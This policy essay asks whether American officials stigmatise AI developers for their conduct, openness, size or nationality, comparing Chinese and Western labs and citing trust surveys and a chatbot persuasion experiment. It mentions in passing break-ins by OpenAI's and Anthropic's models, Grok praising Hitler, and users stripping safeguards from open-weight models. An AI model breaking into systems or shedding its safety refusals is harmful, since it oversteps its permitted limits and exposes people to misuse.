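If stigma follows conduct, labs with poor safeguards or serious lapses should attract it wherever they are based, and lose it when they improve. If it follows openness, every developer that publishes the weights of a capable model should attract it, and a closed Chinese lab should not. If it follows size, it should fall on developers too small to defend themselves in Washington, and Alibaba should attract less of it than Mistral. If it follows nationality, Chinese labs should attract it whatever they do, and Western labs with similar records should escape it.

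The table shows whether each explanation predicts stigma, and then how American officials have treated the developer.

| Case | Conduct | Openness | Size | Nationality | Treatment by American officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Called a "profound threat"; banned from federal agencies |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accused of theft; sanctions threatened |
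| GLM (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trade blacklist; warnings from House committees |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No known ban or warning aimed at it |
| Meta's open models | Partly | Yes | No | No | Senators' letter in 2023; opened to defense agencies in 2024 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No | Yes | No | No | No known objection; officials want more such models |
| Grok (xAI) | Yes | No | No | No | State investigations; Pentagon contract |
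| Leading closed labs | Partly | No | No | No | OpenAI sued by states; Anthropic briefly restricted and labeled a supply chain risk |

The three Chinese cases that have dominated the argument can't settle it, because every explanation predicts the same result for them. The Western cases are more useful. Openness could explain the senators' worries about Meta in 2023, but not the treatment of gpt-oss or the fact that officials were asking for more open models by 2026. Conduct is a poor explanation for the treatment of Grok, which the Pentagon agreed to buy within a week of the model praising Hitler.

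Nationality explains the stigma best, but none of the four explanations accounts for the government labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which seems to have followed Anthropic's defiance of the Pentagon over military use of Claude. Nationality also can't explain why Homeland Security removed DeepSeek but not Alibaba. Size could explain that difference, but so could fame, since DeepSeek was the Chinese lab that Americans had heard of.

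### Small Western developers

The case of Mistral, a French lab, distinguishes the effect of size from that of nationality. Mistral is much smaller than the leading American labs, publishes its weights, and scored below even DeepSeek on the safety index. Yet no American official is known to have called its models a threat. A draft federal purchasing clause would have excluded Mistral, but it would also have excluded every other foreign developer.

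The best defense of this difference in treatment is that Mistral's models are weaker than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 and so pose less risk. That is relevant in 2026, but it doesn't explain why Texas banned DeepSeek in early 2025, when even Amodei thought that current models were not yet dangerous in the way he feared. The fear of data reaching China does explain the ban, and it is a legitimate reason based on nationality, but it is no reason to consider DeepSeek's missing safeguards worse than Mistral's.

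American developers provide a closer match. Reflection's Beam and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are both open and, by Reflection's own tests, about equally capable. Reflection has an agreement to supply the Pentagon, while House committees warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's models. Users could probably strip Beam's too. The match is imperfect because American officials also accuse Z.ai of military ties and Anthropic accuses it of copying, but those accusations don't bear on whether users can remove a model's refusals.

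The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit far smaller than Alibaba, received public money to build open models, so small size does not seem to attract stigma when the developer is American. Just Security expects this pattern to continue under Anthropic's preferred policy, with American authorities approving open models from Mistral, Nvidia, Thinking Machines, the Allen Institute, Google and Reflection, and using unproven claims of distillation to ban Chinese ones. Anthropic would dispute that, since it asks for the same safety tests for everyone.

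Conduct matters more to other audiences. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A sanction for conduct should end when the conduct changes, and South Korea's privacy regulator let DeepSeek's app return after the company changed how it handled data.

### What the public thinks

The cleanest evidence on nationality comes from an experiment in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), in which 403 American adults debated a chatbot in April 2026. The researchers told some participants that an American company had made the chatbot and others that a Chinese company had, but everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the conversation, participants trusted the good intentions and integrity of the "Chinese" chatbot slightly less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26), but rated its competence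 the same. The chatbot shifted participants' views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the two labels.

Nationality alone therefore reduced trust in the chatbot somewhat, since nothing else differed. But the participants had read only a short description of an invented company, which did not mention safety lapses or open weights. The result also suggests that telling people a model is Chinese may do little to protect them from its arguments.

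Surveys of real companies can't isolate nationality in this way. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) ranked 3,198 brands by distrust among people in the United States who knew them. xAI was the fifth most distrusted, and OpenAI, Meta AI and DeepSeek were all among the 55 most distrusted. Among all adults, 16% trusted DeepSeek, 16% distrusted it and 68% had no opinion. Over the previous year, xAI's net trust fell by 5.5 points, the most of any leading AI brand, while DeepSeek's fell by 1.5. These results fit conduct better than nationality as an explanation, though opinions of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, may explain some of them.

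Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. Average net trust, the share who trusted a product minus the share who distrusted it, was +12 for ChatGPT and −4 for both DeepSeek and Meta AI, which is American. In Argentina, DeepSeek scored +3.

A larger poll by the consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, excluding China, which countries' AI models they trusted. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people trusted their own country's models first, then Japan's and America's. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives net trust scores of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China, which came tenth. China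 drew both strong trust and strong distrust. In 11 of the countries, people tended to think China was ahead in AI, so they distrusted its models without thinking them inferior. Liu and colleagues found the same split between competence and intentions.

Trust in governments to regulate AI is a separate question from trust in labs, but it also varies widely by country. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries for *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). A median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the European Union. Just 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China, but more people trusted it than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. People with a favorable view of China were much more likely to trust it on AI (55% against 21% in Turkey), which suggests that many were judging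 the country rather than its rules.

If stigma follows nationality, it could weaken as China's reputation improves. Pew Research Center interviewed 42,151 adults between February and May 2026, and Michigan Public's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026) reports that world opinion had turned in China's favor. But the United States was still well ahead on trust in AI models in the Public First poll that June, so goodwill toward a country doesn't automatically extend to its AI models.

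Chinese users also prefer domestic products. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey of 405 Chinese users. Those with more trust in institutions felt warmer toward DeepSeek, and its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller among those with less trust.

Evidence about the news media is much thinner. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), written for the communications firm CARMA, analyzed 6,006 articles from 45 markets between January and June 2026. The rivalry between the United States and China was among the leading themes, Grok's scandals were behind some of the notable negative headlines, and Anthropic's public profile rose sharply after its clash with the US government. These findings don't show whether journalists judge the same lapse more harshly when a Chinese lab is responsible. No published study appears to compare coverage of similar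 incidents by the developer's nationality. There also seems to be no experiment that describes the same safety lapse to all participants and varies only the developer's country, size and openness, which would test all four explanations at once.

### What a selective taboo does to a general one

American policy on open weights is moving toward a selective taboo, a prohibition enforced against some actors but not others who do the same thing. Its defenders can argue that a norm has to start somewhere, that condemning a rival's dangerous release is politically easier, and that once officials have said why it is dangerous, others can hold them to that reason. The House committees' complaint that Z.ai's refusals can be removed is already a good argument for testing Beam.

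The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that an unequal rule can last. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, but nearly every other country joined. In return, the members without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. By contrast, a ban on Chinese models offers Chinese labs nothing in return for behaving well.

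Zarakol's *What made the modern world hang together* (2014) suggests how such a rule can backfire. It argues that people can believe in a norm and still reject it publicly because of who promotes it. A Chinese researcher who wants limits on open release could then look like an ally of American companies. Adler-Nissen adds that a failed attempt to stigmatize can make the accusers look like the offenders. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have made that easier.

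Little evidence so far suggests that the selective taboo has turned Beijing against the general norm. China drafted export limits on its largest models, partly for safety reasons, even as its officials called American complaints unfair. Chan reports that the two governments had made progress on AI governance, including an American proposal that they notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

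The damage may be greater in the United States, because if officials define the danger as Chinese, American developers have less reason to look for it in their own models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act already tends toward this definition by providing for safety checks on foreign adversaries' models.

A ban based on what a model can do would avoid this. China would have trouble objecting to the principle because, as Just Security points out, it already requires foreign developers to pass its own screening before offering a model to the Chinese public. But Chinese companies would have little reason to trust an American test until it had blocked an American model.
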